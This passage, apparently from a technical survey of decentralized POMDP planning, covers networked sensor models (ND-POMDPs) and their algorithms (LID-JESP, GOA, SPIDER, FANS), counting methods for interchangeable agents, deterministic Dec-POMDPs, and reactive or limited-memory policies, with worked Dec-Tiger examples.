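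In principle, bilinear programming also works without transition independence. Petrik and Zilberstein show how to write any two-agent Dec-POMDP as a bilinear program by using a variable for each sequence of actions and observations instead of each local state. The program is then exponentially larger than the original problem, because its variables represent histories that agents with independent transitions could ignore.

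## Sensor networks in which only neighbours share rewards

A rover in the coverage set algorithm knows its own local state and can act without using its history. A sensor in a network that tracks a moving vehicle can do neither, because all the sensors watch the same vehicle and their readings contain errors. Turning one sensor still affects neither the vehicle nor what the others detect. *Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Nair, Varakantham and colleagues, 2005) introduced a model for such teams, the networked distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP). As Dibangoye and colleagues point out, it makes the same assumptions about independent transitions and observations as the Dec-MDPs of the previous section. It drops the requirement that the agents' observations together reveal the state, but it requires the team's reward to be a sum of terms that each involve one agent or a small group.

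### The model

The state has one part per agent, as before, plus a part sᵤ that no agent can influence, such as the positions of the targets. Nair and colleagues call this the unaffectable state. It changes on its own, and each local state depends only on its previous value, on sᵤ and on its own agent's action:

P(s′ | s, a) = Pᵤ(sᵤ′ | sᵤ) × P₁(s₁′ | s₁, sᵤ, a₁) × … × Pₙ(sₙ′ | sₙ, sᵤ, aₙ).

Each agent's observation likewise depends only on its own local state, its own action and sᵤ. The reward is

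R(s, a) = Σ Rₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, aₗ),

where l runs over groups of agents, and sₗ and aₗ are the local states and actions of the group's members. Drawing a link between the agents in each group gives the interaction graph, and two agents are neighbours if some term involves them both.

The sensors share their surroundings, which creates the same difficulty that rain caused for the rovers. A sensor that detects a target learns something about what its neighbours have probably detected, so its policy has to depend on its history, which makes it a tree again.

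### Five sensors in the shape of a P

In the largest test problem of 2005, sensors 2, 3, 4 and 5 stand at the corners of a square, in that order, and sensor 1 stands outside it next to sensor 2. The graph has five links, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 2–5, and looks like a letter P lying on its side. Each link stands for an area that the sensors at both ends can scan. The reward is

R = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅ + R₁₂ + R₂₃ + R₃₄ + R₄₅ + R₂₅,

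where the first five terms are the sensors' own scanning costs and the other five are rewards for tracking.

One target moves among three of the areas and a second target between the other two. Either may also be absent, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 states that the sensors cannot affect. The team receives a reward of 90 for the first target, or 70 for the second, if both sensors next to it scan its area at the same time. Each sensor that scans unsuccessfully adds −5 to the reward, and a sensor that switches off adds 0. If sensors 1 and 2 find the first target, sensors 3 and 4 find the second, and sensor 5 scans an empty area, the team's reward for that step is 90 + 70 − 5 = 155. A sensor's own reading misses a target with probability 0.2 and falsely indicates one in an empty area with probability 0.1.

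### Why only neighbours matter

Nair and colleagues proved that an agent's best response depends only on its neighbours' policies, a property they call locality of interaction. Their proof works backwards from the last step.

1. At the last step, the team's value is just the reward, which is a sum of one term per group.
2. One step earlier, take the future value of a single term, such as R₃₄. It depends on the targets and on what sensors 3 and 4 observe and do. The expectation also runs over everything that sensors 1, 2 and 5 might observe, but those probabilities are separate factors that add up to 1, so they drop out.
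3. Repeating this step back to the start splits the value of the whole joint policy into one value per term, and each of these depends only on the policies of the agents in that term.

Sensor 1's policy affects only the values of R₁ and R₁₂, so its best response depends only on sensor 2's policy. Any increase in the sum of these two values raises the team's total by the same amount. The best response depends on sensor 2's policy alone because the sensors are independent. If sensor 3 could jam sensor 2, sensor 2's observations would depend on sensor 3's policy, and so would the value of R₁₂.

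Locality greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider, even in this small network. Before the last of three steps, sensor 1 needs a belief over 48 combinations of the 12 target states and sensor 2's four possible histories. Without locality, it would have to consider the histories of all four other sensors, giving 3,072 combinations.

### Local search between neighbours

Because only neighbours share rewards, planning can be treated as a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). In a DCOP, each node of a graph is assigned a value from a list, each link has a score that depends on the values at its two ends, and the aim is to maximise the total score. Here, each node is an agent and its value is the agent's entire policy. DCOP algorithms can therefore be used, although the lists are very long. At horizon 3, a sensor with three actions and two observations has 2,187 policies,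 as many as an agent in Dec-Tiger.

LID-JESP (locally interacting distributed JESP) combines alternating best response with a DCOP algorithm called distributed breakout. Each agent starts with a random policy and sends it to its neighbours. In every round, each agent computes its best response and tells its neighbours how much it would gain by switching. It switches only if its gain is the largest in its neighbourhood, with ties going to the agent with the lowest number. Neighbours therefore never switch in the same round, so each switch raises the team's value by the full gain the agent computed, and the value rises until it reaches a local optimum. Agents that are not neighbours can switch in the same round.

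The agents determine when to stop without a central controller. Each agent counts the rounds in which it has had nothing to gain, and lowers its count to match any neighbour's smaller count. Information about a possible improvement therefore spreads one link per round. Once an agent's count equals the greatest distance between any two agents, which is three links in the P, it can stop because no agent can improve.

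LID-JESP can still settle on a poor joint policy. For example, three sensors might stand in a row, with the first target between sensors 1 and 2 and the second between sensors 2 and 3. Under the published movement probabilities, the first target is present 5/7 of the time in the long run and the second 8/13 of the time. For a single decision with no earlier readings, scanning for the first target is worth 5/7 × 90 − 2/7 × 10, or about 61.4, and scanning for the second is worth about 39.2. Sensor 2 can help with only one of them. If sensors 2 and 3 scan for the second target while sensor 1 is off, sensor 1 gains nothing by scanning alone and sensor 2 loses by turning away from sensor 3, so LID-JESP stops at 39.2 instead of reaching 61.4.

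Nair and colleagues ran LID-JESP on rows of three and four sensors up to horizon 6, and on the P up to horizon 5. At the longer horizons, it was about ten times as fast as both JESP and a version of LID-JESP that treated every pair of sensors as neighbours. On the P at horizon 2, LID-JESP took 4.2 rounds on average and JESP took 10.6. LID-JESP computed about twice as many best responses, because all the agents compute one in every round, but each one took much less computation.

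Finding a best response still takes a lot of computation for an agent with many neighbours. Varakantham (2007), in *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, reduced this computation by keeping a separate belief for each link and adding up the links' values only when the agent chooses an action. In a cross-shaped network, the central agent has four neighbours, each with eight possible histories before the fourth step. A joint belief covers 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of histories, whereas four separate beliefs cover 4 × 8 = 32 histories. The resulting policies are the same, and the run time on the cross at horizon 4 fell by more than a factor of ten.

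Varakantham also tried letting every agent that could gain switch with probability 0.9, whatever its neighbours did. This was faster, but reached lower values on three of the four networks tested. The thesis says the team's value is still guaranteed always to rise. This looks like a mistake, because the proof depends on neighbours not switching together. In the two-action game from the first section, if the team starts at A, B, both agents could switch at once, moving the team to B, A, where it still loses 10.

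### Global search on a tree

The 2005 paper also gives an exact method, the global optimal algorithm (GOA), which works best when the graph is a tree. For the row of three sensors, sensor 2 is the root. For each policy of sensor 2, GOA finds the best response of sensor 1 and, separately, the best response of sensor 3. It then picks the policy of sensor 2 with the highest total. In the single-decision example, the totals are 61.4 for looking towards sensor 1, 39.2 for looking towards sensor 3 and 0 for switching off, so GOA has sensor 2 look towards sensor 1 and avoids the local optimum.

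At horizon 3, three sensors in a row have about 10 billion joint policies, but GOA examines only the pairs of policies on each link, about 4.8 million per link and 9.6 million in all. Each sensor added to the row adds another 4.8 million pairs, so a row of 15 needs about 67 million, although it has about 10⁵⁰ joint policies. GOA can therefore handle many agents, but increasing the horizon is still a problem. At horizon 4, a single link has about 206 trillion pairs, as many as Dec-Tiger.

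Loops in the graph add to the computation. In the P, GOA can break the loop by fixing sensor 2's policy, solve the remaining tree, and repeat this for each of sensor 2's policies. The sensors in the P have a fourth action, scanning vertically, so each has 16,384 policies at horizon 3, and the search covers nearly nine trillion combinations. A graph that joins every agent to every other would remove the saving.

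### SPIDER: branch and bound with a guarantee

*Letting loose a SPIDER on a network of POMDPs* (Varakantham, Marecki and colleagues, 2007) presents SPIDER, a search algorithm that avoids examining most of these pairs. SPIDER arranges the agents in a tree, with the most connected near the top, and assigns policies from the root downwards. Where the graph has loops, the tree allows extra links between an agent and those above it. For each policy of an agent, SPIDER computes an upper bound on the team's reward by assuming that the agents further down see the full state. It tries the policies with the highest bounds first and discards any policy whose bound is below the value of a complete joint policy already found.

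In the row of three, suppose sensor 2 looks towards sensor 1. If sensor 1 could see the targets, it would scan only when the first target was present, which gives an upper bound of about 62.9. The upper bound for looking towards sensor 3 is about 41.2. SPIDER follows the first option and finds a joint policy worth 61.4. Because this exceeds 41.2, SPIDER never has to work out how sensor 3 should respond if sensor 2 looks towards it.

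A further version, SPIDER-ABS, saves time by bounding groups of policies at once. It might start with the partial policy "scan east first", bound every policy that begins that way, and fill in the later actions only if the bound is high enough. Both versions are guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

Two approximate versions of SPIDER prune more aggressively. If the best joint policy so far is worth 234 and another option has a bound of 238, exact SPIDER must explore that option.

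- VAX discards an option if its bound exceeds the current best by less than a chosen amount ε, so ε = 5 is enough to discard this one. The final loss is at most ε times the number of leaves in the tree.
- PAX discards an option if a chosen percentage of its bound is below the current best. At 98 per cent the bound shrinks to 233.2, so this option goes too. The final value is at least that percentage of the optimum, which is a sensible guarantee here because the sensors can always switch off and earn 0.

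With a horizon of 3 and a limit of 10,000 seconds, SPIDER-ABS was 230 times as fast as GOA on the row of three sensors and 58 times as fast on the row of four. It also solved the stars of four and five sensors, on which GOA ran out of time. On the five-sensor star, VAX was 15 times faster than SPIDER-ABS and PAX was 8 times faster. None of the exact methods finished on the P-shaped network.

The guarantees were very loose. At horizon 4 on the row of three, lowering PAX's percentage from 70 to 30 made it 170 times faster without changing the value of the result. Raising ε from 60 to 140 on the four-sensor star made VAX 73 times faster, again without changing the value. But this star has three leaves if the centre is the root, so VAX guaranteed only a loss of at most 420. Under the 2005 rewards, even perfect tracking of both targets earns no more than 640 over four steps, so a user who did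 not know the optimum would have had little assurance that the answer was good.

### FANS: more memory for the agents that need it

SPIDER's policy trees still grow with the horizon. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Marecki, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) replaces them with finite-state controllers, each with a fixed set of memory nodes. Its algorithm, FANS, starts with small controllers and uses a search like SPIDER's to find the best joint policy of that size. It then adds nodes to some of the agents' controllers and searches again, until the improvement falls below a threshold.

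Evaluating a joint policy takes much less computation with controllers than with trees. The work grows exponentially with the horizon for trees, because every combination of histories is a separate case, but only linearly for controllers, because an agent's current node replaces its history. The number of possible controllers doesn't depend on the horizon, but it rises steeply with the number of nodes. A sensor with four actions and two observations has 256 controllers with two nodes and 46,656 with three, which is more than its 16,384 trees at horizon 3. It is therefore essential to give extra nodes only to the agents that need them.

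Marecki and colleagues compared several rules for choosing those agents. Equality gives every agent another node. Link picks the pair of neighbours with the most to gain according to an optimistic estimate, and Node uses a similar estimate to pick half of the agents. Greedy starts with the agents that have the most neighbours. The table gives the values at horizon 3. An asterisk marks a run that hit the 10,000-second limit, where the value is the best found by then.

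| Network | Sensors | SPIDER | Equality | Link | Node | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 4 | 226.6 | 226.6 | 226.6 | 226.6 | 226.6 |
| Star | 5 | 114.4 | 114.4 | 113.8 | 90.1 | 114.4 |
| P | 5 | – | 143.9 | 143.9 | 143.9 | 143.9 |
| H | 7 | – | 142.8 | 132.3 | 106.7 | 106.7 |
| Helix | 11 | – | 113.3* | 80.8 | 32.2 | 80.8 |
| 3D | 15 | – | 332.4* | 332.4 | 278.2 | 332.4 |
| 3D, other target paths | 15 | – | 322.7* | 207.2 | 207.2 | 304.9 |

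On the P-shaped network, the value of 143.9 is within 5 per cent of an upper bound from SPIDER. FANS was also far faster than the older methods. On the row of four sensors at horizon 6, FANS with the Node rule took 0.73 seconds, compared with 309 seconds for LID-JESP. The 15-sensor networks had three times as many agents as SPIDER could handle.

No rule is reliable on the larger networks. Node is the fastest, and Marecki and colleagues put its loss at up to 35 per cent. On the helix, however, it reached only 32.2, which is 72 per cent below Equality's 113.3. FANS finds the best joint policy for the controller sizes it has tried, but it gives no bound on the improvement larger controllers would bring. It can also stop too early if one more round of nodes brings little improvement but two would bring a lot.

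### Why the worst case stays as hard

Nair and colleagues cite the NEXP-completeness of general Dec-POMDPs and do not classify their own model, but the answer follows from the tiling game in the first section, in its 2000 version. Nothing the agents do in that game affects the draw of the two squares or what they see. The game is therefore an ND-POMDP with two agents and one link, in which the squares are the unaffectable state. Since ND-POMDPs are also a special case of Dec-POMDPs, solving them is NEXP-complete. (The case that Goldman and Zilberstein left open is a different one, without shared random surroundings.)

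A sparse graph cannot remove this difficulty, because it arises even on a single link. In practice, the difficulty limits the horizon. *Introducing Communication in Dis-POMDPs with Locality of Interaction* (Tasaki, Yabu and colleagues, 2010) puts the longest workable horizon at around 4 for SPIDER and 6 for LID-JESP. It extends the horizon by letting the agents pool their histories every few steps, so that each agent needs several short policy trees instead of one long one. With two steps between exchanges, four sensors could plan for 20 steps.

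On three sensors at horizon 3, SPIDER took 20.8 seconds to find a policy with a value of 141.9. The version with communication took 0.39 seconds, but its policy had a value of only 87.05, partly because it used one of the three steps to communicate. Communication also removes locality. After an exchange, the agents continue from a shared belief that depends on everyone's observations, so sensor 1's best response depends on sensors far outside its neighbourhood. SPIDER's guarantee of an optimal policy no longer holds.

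### Later uses of the model

Some later work relaxes the assumptions. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (2015) computes upper bounds for parts of a larger problem without requiring transition independence. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) treats the ND-POMDP as a special case of a general theory in which an agent plans against a summary of how the others influence it. This summary is compact for an ND-POMDP, and the ND-POMDP's graph could make searching over summaries more efficient.

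In recent work on learning, the graph usually describes communication instead of rewards. In *IMAGINE*, Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) call their model of drones exploring a building an ND-POMDP, but their graph records which drones are in radio range at each moment. All the drones receive the same reward for newly mapped area, and the definition does not require independent transitions. The locality result does not apply to this model, because two drones out of radio range can still both map the same room, so each one's best response depends on the other's policy. The paper trains the drones by reinforcement learning and reports coverage above 95 per cent in three of its test levels. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) also defines a networked game with a changing communication graph, in which the agents communicate only during training.

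The problem that the reward graph addressed persists. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Distributed Networks for 6G* (2025) argues that a single shared reward becomes impractical in large wireless networks, because estimating the value of a joint action then requires information from every agent.

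## Interchangeable agents and deterministic worlds

When one robot can block another's door, transition independence fails, and so do the methods of the last two sections. Two other assumptions allow agents to interfere with each other. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number taking each action matters, not which ones. If the world is deterministic, every action has a predictable effect and every observation is exact, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state.

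### Counting agents instead of listing them

*Lifting DecPOMDPs for Nanoscale Systems* (Braun, Fischer et al., 2021) describes a medical test built from DNA. Thousands of nanosensors of four types float in a sample. When a sensor meets its disease marker, it opens and releases a DNA tile. If all four kinds of tile are plentiful, they assemble into a message molecule, and nanobots that detect it respond, for example with a fluorescent dye. Such a network can have hundreds of thousands of devices but only a few types. A DecPOMDP's tables need an entry for every joint action, and 100 devices with two actions each already have about 10³⁰ joint actions.

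Karabulut and Braun, in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, divide the agents into groups and set two conditions for the members of a group:

- They have the same actions and the same possible observations.
- Reordering the members' actions changes neither the transition probabilities nor the reward, and reordering their observations does not change the observation probabilities.

The second condition requires T(s′ | s, θ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a) and R(s, θ(a)) = R(s, a) for any reordering θ of a group's actions. Dec-Tiger meets this condition because its reward does not depend on which agent listens and which opens a door.

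Suppose 12 interchangeable agents each choose action a or b. There are 495 ways for 8 of them to choose a and 4 to choose b, and all have the same effect. One histogram, which records only the two counts, can therefore replace 495 table entries. The 4,096 joint actions reduce to 13 histograms. In general, n agents with m actions have (n + m − 1)! / (n! (m − 1)!) histograms, which grows only polynomially with n if m is fixed.

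The condition requires more than identical agents, because the state s is the same on both sides of the equation. Two identically built robots fail it if the state records where each one is. For example, if the robot at the door pushes and the robot at the desk waits, swapping their actions leaves the door shut. The assumption suits agents with no individual state, such as sensors in a well-mixed liquid that all respond to the same disease.

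### Why the number of policies explodes

Braun, Gehrke and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting in multi-agent systems under uncertainty*, used histograms to represent each group's actions and observations. This made the tables small but greatly increased the number of policies. For example, a group of twelve agents with two actions and two observations each has 13 possible observation histograms, and its policy tree needs a branch for each. A two-step tree therefore has 14 nodes, and each node can hold any of 13 action histograms. This gives 13¹⁴ trees, far more than the 8¹² ways of giving each agent its own two-step tree. Both the base and the exponent of 13¹⁴ grow with the number of agents.

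Agents also cannot follow many of these trees without communicating. In Dec-Tiger, one such tree requires the agents to open a door only if both heard the tiger on the same side, which neither agent can check.

### Counting policies

Karabulut and Braun keep each agent's actions and observations separate, and instead count how many agents follow each policy tree. With two actions and two observations, there are eight two-step trees. In one possible plan, 11 agents follow the first tree and one follows the second. The table compares the number of plans for 12 such agents.

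| Horizon | A tree for each agent | Counting actions and observations | Counting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 50,388 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁰³ | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ |

Members of a group can still follow different trees, and sometimes they should. For example, if two identical network nodes share a channel, one should send while the other waits. The 2021 paper suggested that a single action per group might be enough, which would rule this out.

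Agents that follow the same tree and have the same history so far are still interchangeable, so the method evaluates a plan by counting their next observations in a histogram. It then multiplies the probability of one matching joint observation by the number of joint observations that the histogram represents. If both agents in Dec-Tiger listen, for example, one hears the tiger on each side with probability 2 × 0.1275, because either agent could be the one that is wrong. Karabulut and Braun prove that the best value under this counting is the same as in the original problem. They find the best plan by building longer trees from shorter ones and removing dominated policies, with one test per group instead of one per agent.

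The number of plans is at most N^(Kp), where N is the number of agents, K the number of groups and p the number of trees available to one agent. This is polynomial in N, and so is the running time, as long as the following stay fixed:

- the number of groups;
- the horizon;
- the number of actions and observations each agent has.

The number of states must not grow with the number of agents either. With 100 agents and a horizon of 2, counting how many agents follow each plan, instead of tracking which agent follows which, reduces the number of joint plans from 2 × 10⁹⁰ to about 26 billion.

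However, the exponent depends on p, which is already 2,187 for Dec-Tiger at horizon 3, so polynomial growth is little practical help. The saving is also limited for small teams, because a histogram of n agents represents at most n! different assignments. With two agents, it at best halves the number of plans.

Karabulut and Braun present proofs and a worked example but no experiments. In the example, Dec-Tiger at horizon 2, the 729 pairs of policies become 378 counted plans, while counting actions and observations gives 1,296. (The paper also prints 216 for the last figure, which leaves out the choice of the first action.) They conclude that the method is worthwhile only when there are many agents relative to the number of policies.

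A stronger assumption makes counting unnecessary. Gehrke, Karabulut and colleagues, in *Exploiting Structure in Decision Making*, describe isomorphic groups, in which the model splits into one identical factor per agent, so a single factor can stand for the whole group. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that every isomorphic group meets the counting condition, but not every group that meets the condition is isomorphic. The agents in Dec-Tiger, for example, meet the condition but are not an isomorphic group. The tiger never moves when both agents listen, so the factor for listening would have to assign probability 0 to the tiger moving. The product of the two factors would then also be 0 when one agent listens and the other opens a door, but the tiger actually moves half the time in that case.

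### Teams that are only roughly interchangeable

Real devices differ, since a nanosensor's surroundings affect which markers it meets. Braun, Fischer and colleagues themselves call the environment of these networks extremely heterogeneous.

One remedy is to use more groups, which keeps the method exact but reduces the saving. Splitting the 12 agents into two groups of six raises the number of plans at horizon 2 from 50,388 to about 2.9 million, and putting each agent in its own group removes the saving entirely.

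The planner can instead ignore the differences. The proof that the best value is unchanged then no longer applies, because the plan specifies how many agents follow each tree but not which ones. If only the rewards differ, and the simplified reward is always within ε of the true one, then each plan's value over h steps is wrong by at most εh, so the chosen plan is at most 2εh worse than the best one. The loss from ignoring differences in sensors or movements is harder to bound, because their effects can build up from step to step.

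For very large teams, mean field methods approximate counts with proportions. *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (2023) reduces the problem to a single-agent MDP and gives optimality guarantees for using the solution in a finite swarm. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows a few agents to differ from the rest. Karabulut and Braun suggest coarser histograms as a future approximation, because a plan rarely depends on a difference of one agent.

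### When only the start is uncertain

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) defines a deterministic Dec-POMDP (Det-Dec-POMDP) as one where all transition and observation probabilities are 0 or 1. The current state and joint action therefore determine the next state and what every agent observes, and only the starting state is random.

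The main example is a team version of the Canadian Traveller Problem. Robots cross a map on which some paths may be closed, and a robot learns whether a path is open only by reaching one of its ends. The assumption of determinism fits high-level plans for robots in warehouses, where stock may block a route, or in forests. At that level, "go to the next junction" nearly always works, and a sensor can reliably detect whether the way ahead is clear.

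Uncertainty about the starting state is enough to make joint histories multiply. Suppose robot 1 stands beside a path that is closed with probability 0.3, and robot 2 beside another that is closed with probability 0.4. After each robot looks at its path once, there are four possible joint histories, with probabilities 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42. Robot 1 still does not know what robot 2 has seen. Each additional uncertain path doubles the number of starting states, so 14 paths give 16,384. The planner also has to compare joint policies that send the robots to look at different paths, and each policy produces different histories.

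Even so, determinism lowers the worst-case complexity. In *Qualitative Planning under Partial Observability in Multi-Agent Domains*, Brafman, Shani and Zilberstein (2013) studied a related model that lists possible outcomes without probabilities. They proved it NEXP-complete, but suspected that it would be easier with deterministic transitions. A Det-Dec-POMDP is indeed easier when the horizon is no longer than the number of states, because the problem is then in NP. Under a fixed joint policy, each starting state leads to exactly one joint history, so the team needs instructions for at most one joint history per starting state at each step, and a computer can check these in polynomial time. This result is of limited use because the number of states is exponential in the number of uncertain paths.

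### The iterative planner

Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning (IDPP), an algorithm by You et al., is a form of alternating best response, like JESP. Each agent's policy is a finite-state controller.

1. The planner works out what the team would do if everyone could see the full state.
2. It computes a starting controller for each agent, on the assumption that the others act in this ideal way.
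3. It replaces one controller at a time with a best response until the team's value stops changing.

Finding each best response is a deterministic problem. A partner's memory node determines its action, the joint action determines the next state and all the observations, and the partner's observation determines its next node. If the state includes the partners' nodes, the agent faces a single-agent POMDP in which only the initial state is uncertain.

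IDPP solves these problems with DetMCVI. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (Schutz, You and colleagues, 2025) develops this solver from a general method that estimates values by random simulation. In a deterministic world, one simulated run from a state gives a controller's exact value there, and the solver can store and reuse the result. The number of states the agent considers possible never grows, because each state has only one successor. On single-robot navigation problems with about 10²³ states, DetMCVI's controllers had 39 nodes on average and reached the goal in 99.7 per cent of trials. The best competing method reached the goal in 79.6 per cent, with policy trees of about 13,900 nodes. On a map made by guiding a legged robot through a forest, DetMCVI succeeded in 95 per cent of trials on average.

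### Results on large problems

You et al. tested IDPP on team navigation and on a collecting task. In the collecting task, robots that see only the squares around them deliver boxes whose positions they do not initially know. The table compares IDPP with MCJESP, an earlier version of JESP that finds controllers by random simulation. Values are average discounted rewards, and times are in seconds.

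| Problem | States | Starting states | IDPP value | IDPP time | MCJESP value | MCJESP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 5 uncertain paths | 2,600 | 32 | 912.7 | 1.8 | 874.4 | 159 |
| Navigation, 8 | 65,500 | 256 | 867.6 | 15.3 | 743.8 | 198 |
| Navigation, 12 | 1.05 million | 4,096 | 798.5 | 571 | 459.6 | 1,381 |
| Navigation, 14 | over 10 million | 16,384 | 873.2 | 1,707 | 531.1 | 4,116 |
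| Collecting, 2 boxes | 4,700 | 30 | 184.4 | 2.4 | 177.5 | 384 |
| Collecting, 3 boxes | 52,900 | 112 | 267.7 | 44.6 | 253.0 | 629 |
| Collecting, 4 boxes | 2.82 million | about 2,730 | 315.6 | 4,662 | 237.1 | 8,510 |

InfJESP, which solves each best response with an explicit model, did slightly better on the smallest problem of each kind (918.4 and 186.4) but could not handle the larger ones. On the largest navigation problem, the learning algorithm MAPPO reached only 252.8 after 10,000 training episodes. The optimal search method MAA* ran out of memory on the smallest navigation problem at horizon 10.

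The true optimum is therefore unknown, but the rewards give a rough upper limit. In the navigation problems, each of the two robots receives 500 for reaching its goal and loses some reward with every move, so no joint policy can have a value above 1,000. The result on the largest map is therefore at least 87 per cent of the optimum. The largest collecting problem has four boxes worth 100 each, which gives a limit of 400, so the result there is at least 79 per cent of the optimum.

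IDPP guarantees only a local optimum, which You and colleagues call a Nash equilibrium, and only if the best responses are exact. A solver with limited time may not find exact best responses. Every test used two agents. Larger teams would be harder because the best-response problem has to include a memory node for every partner.

Brafman and colleagues had already shown that determinism helps if any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable. They translated box-pushing problems into classical planning, where the state is known and nothing is random, and required an agent to act the same way in situations it could not tell apart. Their method solved a problem with 59,049 states in 66 seconds, while the exact solver GMAA*-ICE failed. On a problem with 7,776 states, their method took 48 seconds and GMAA*-ICE took 733. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since GMAA*-ICE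 was searching for the best plan.

### A little randomness

You et al. warn against using IDPP when transitions or observations are random. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 2, for example, a planner that assumed perfect hearing would have both agents listen once and then open the door opposite the sound, for a predicted reward of 18. Because each agent actually hears correctly only 85 per cent of the time, the policy's expected reward is about −14.2. With 99 per cent accuracy it would be 15.6. The policy beats listening twice only if accuracy is above about 90 per cent.

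A modeller can also keep the randomness by moving it into the starting state. If a robot's wheels may slip on any of 20 moves, the starting state can include a hidden list of the moves on which they will slip. The world is then deterministic, but each original starting state becomes 2²⁰ starting states, or about a million. Brafman and colleagues mention this approach for their own planner and expect it to increase both solution time and solution size.

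## Policies that act on the latest observation and a few memory states

A planner can also keep all of the domain's randomness and limit each agent to a fixed amount of memory. Each agent then needs only a small table for each step, however long it has been acting.

### Reactive policies and agent-state policies

A reactive policy chooses each action based only on the latest observation. In a finite-horizon problem, the choice can also depend on the time step. An agent-state policy adds a small memory that takes one of k values. At each step, the agent looks up its observation and current memory state in a table, which gives an action and the next memory state. A reactive policy is the case k = 1. Mahajan (2026), in *Efficiently searching for good agent state based policies in Dec-POMDPs*, points out that no real system can remember everything, and lists windows of recent observations, finite-state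 machines and recurrent neural networks as forms of limited memory.

For an agent with |A| actions and |O| observations, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the number of policy trees for horizon h as |A| raised to the power (|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1). A reactive policy needs one action for the first step and one per observation for each later step, so the exponent falls to 1 + |O|(h − 1). The table compares the numbers for one agent in Dec-Tiger, assuming the agent starts in a fixed memory state.

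| Horizon | Policy trees | Reactive policies | Policies with two memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,187 | 243 | 629,856 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 2,187 | 816,293,376 |
| 10 | about 10⁴⁸⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 20 | about 10⁵⁰⁰²⁹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁵⁸ |

At short horizons there are more two-state tables than trees, because many tables describe the same behaviour. For instance, swapping the names of the memory states gives a different table but the same behaviour. At longer horizons there are far fewer tables than trees, although the number of tables still grows exponentially.

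Agents with full histories never need to randomise. With limited memory, this remains true only if the rule can change over time. Suppose an agent that observes nothing earns 1 for doing A and then B. A rule that changes between the steps earns 1, while a fixed rule earns 0 if it is deterministic and 0.25 on average if it tosses a coin each time. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a similar example with three hidden states, where the best fixed rule takes one of two actions with probability about 0.39. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) also shows that policies that vary with time can outperform fixed ones.

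Finding the best policy can be hard even when each policy is a small table. Each agent in Becker and colleagues' NP-completeness proof makes only one decision, so it has no history that a reactive policy would ignore. Finding the best reactive joint policy is therefore NP-hard too. If the rule must stay the same at every step, the problem is hard even for one agent. *My Brain is Full* (2013) reports this for an agent that uses only its current observation, and Vlassis (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, proves it for a randomising agent that receives no observations. Adding memory does not change the type of problem. *My Brain is Full* explains that a planner can treat the memory as part of the world, which turns a policy with k memory states into a reactive policy for a larger problem.

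### What one hearing is worth in Dec-Tiger

In Dec-Tiger, opening a door after hearing the tiger once is worse than listening again. If both agents do it, they too often open different doors, and the step is worth about −12.2, compared with −2 if both listen. If only one agent opens a door and the other listens, the step is worth −7.5. Opening becomes worthwhile when an agent has heard the tiger twice on the same side, but a reactive agent no longer has the first observation when it receives the second. Two memory states are enough for the optimal three-step plan, worth 5.19, because each agent can store the first observation and compare it with the second.

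A reactive team can still do better than always listening, because the tiger's position can serve as a crude memory. Suppose both agents listen, and then each opens the right door if it hears the tiger on the left and listens otherwise. If the tiger is on the right, both agents usually listen and it stays there. If it is on the left, at least one agent nearly always opens a door, which sends the tiger to a random side. Afterwards the tiger is on the right with probability 0.675. The agents listen again and then do the same with the sides reversed, now with the odds in their favour. The first round of opening is worth −5.8 and the second +2.1. Over 20 steps, this alternation earns about −24.9, compared with −40 for listening throughout.

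### The early reactive approach

In *A heuristic approach for solving decentralized-POMDP* (2002), Chadès and colleagues proposed a planning heuristic that assumes agents have no memory and the team's reward is a sum of local rewards. They considered finding an optimal solution unrealistic for designing cooperative agents because the problem is NEXP-complete. They tested the heuristic on the pursuit problem, in which several agents try to catch a prey, and found that it worked well within a few iterations.

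Nair and colleagues objected a year later that this approach essentially sidesteps the problem. Besides removing memory, Chadès and colleagues defined the rewards and transitions over observations instead of states, which reduces the problem to an MDP with several agents. In Dec-Tiger, such a model could not represent how evidence accumulates. If both agents keep listening, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left once will hear it there again with probability 0.745, and an agent that has heard it there twice will do so with probability 0.83. A model whose only state is the latest observation must assign the same probability in both cases.

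The criticism does not apply to reactive planners that keep the true states in their calculations and limit only what the agents use when they act.

### A dynamic programme over memory states

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) takes this approach. Its algorithm, RS-CPI, improves one agent at a time, as JESP does, but each update changes that agent's rule for a single time step.

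The method works because, once every agent's table is fixed, the world's state, the observations and the memory states together form a Markov chain. The planner can therefore evaluate a joint policy without listing histories. Leaving aside the risk-seeking part, an update has four stages.

1. A backward pass computes the value of each joint action and choice of next memory states. Write z′ for the memory states that the agents move to. Then Q(s, a, z′) at step t is R(s, a) plus the expected Q at step t + 1, averaged over the next state, the next observations and what the agents' tables prescribe there. At the last step, Q is just the reward.
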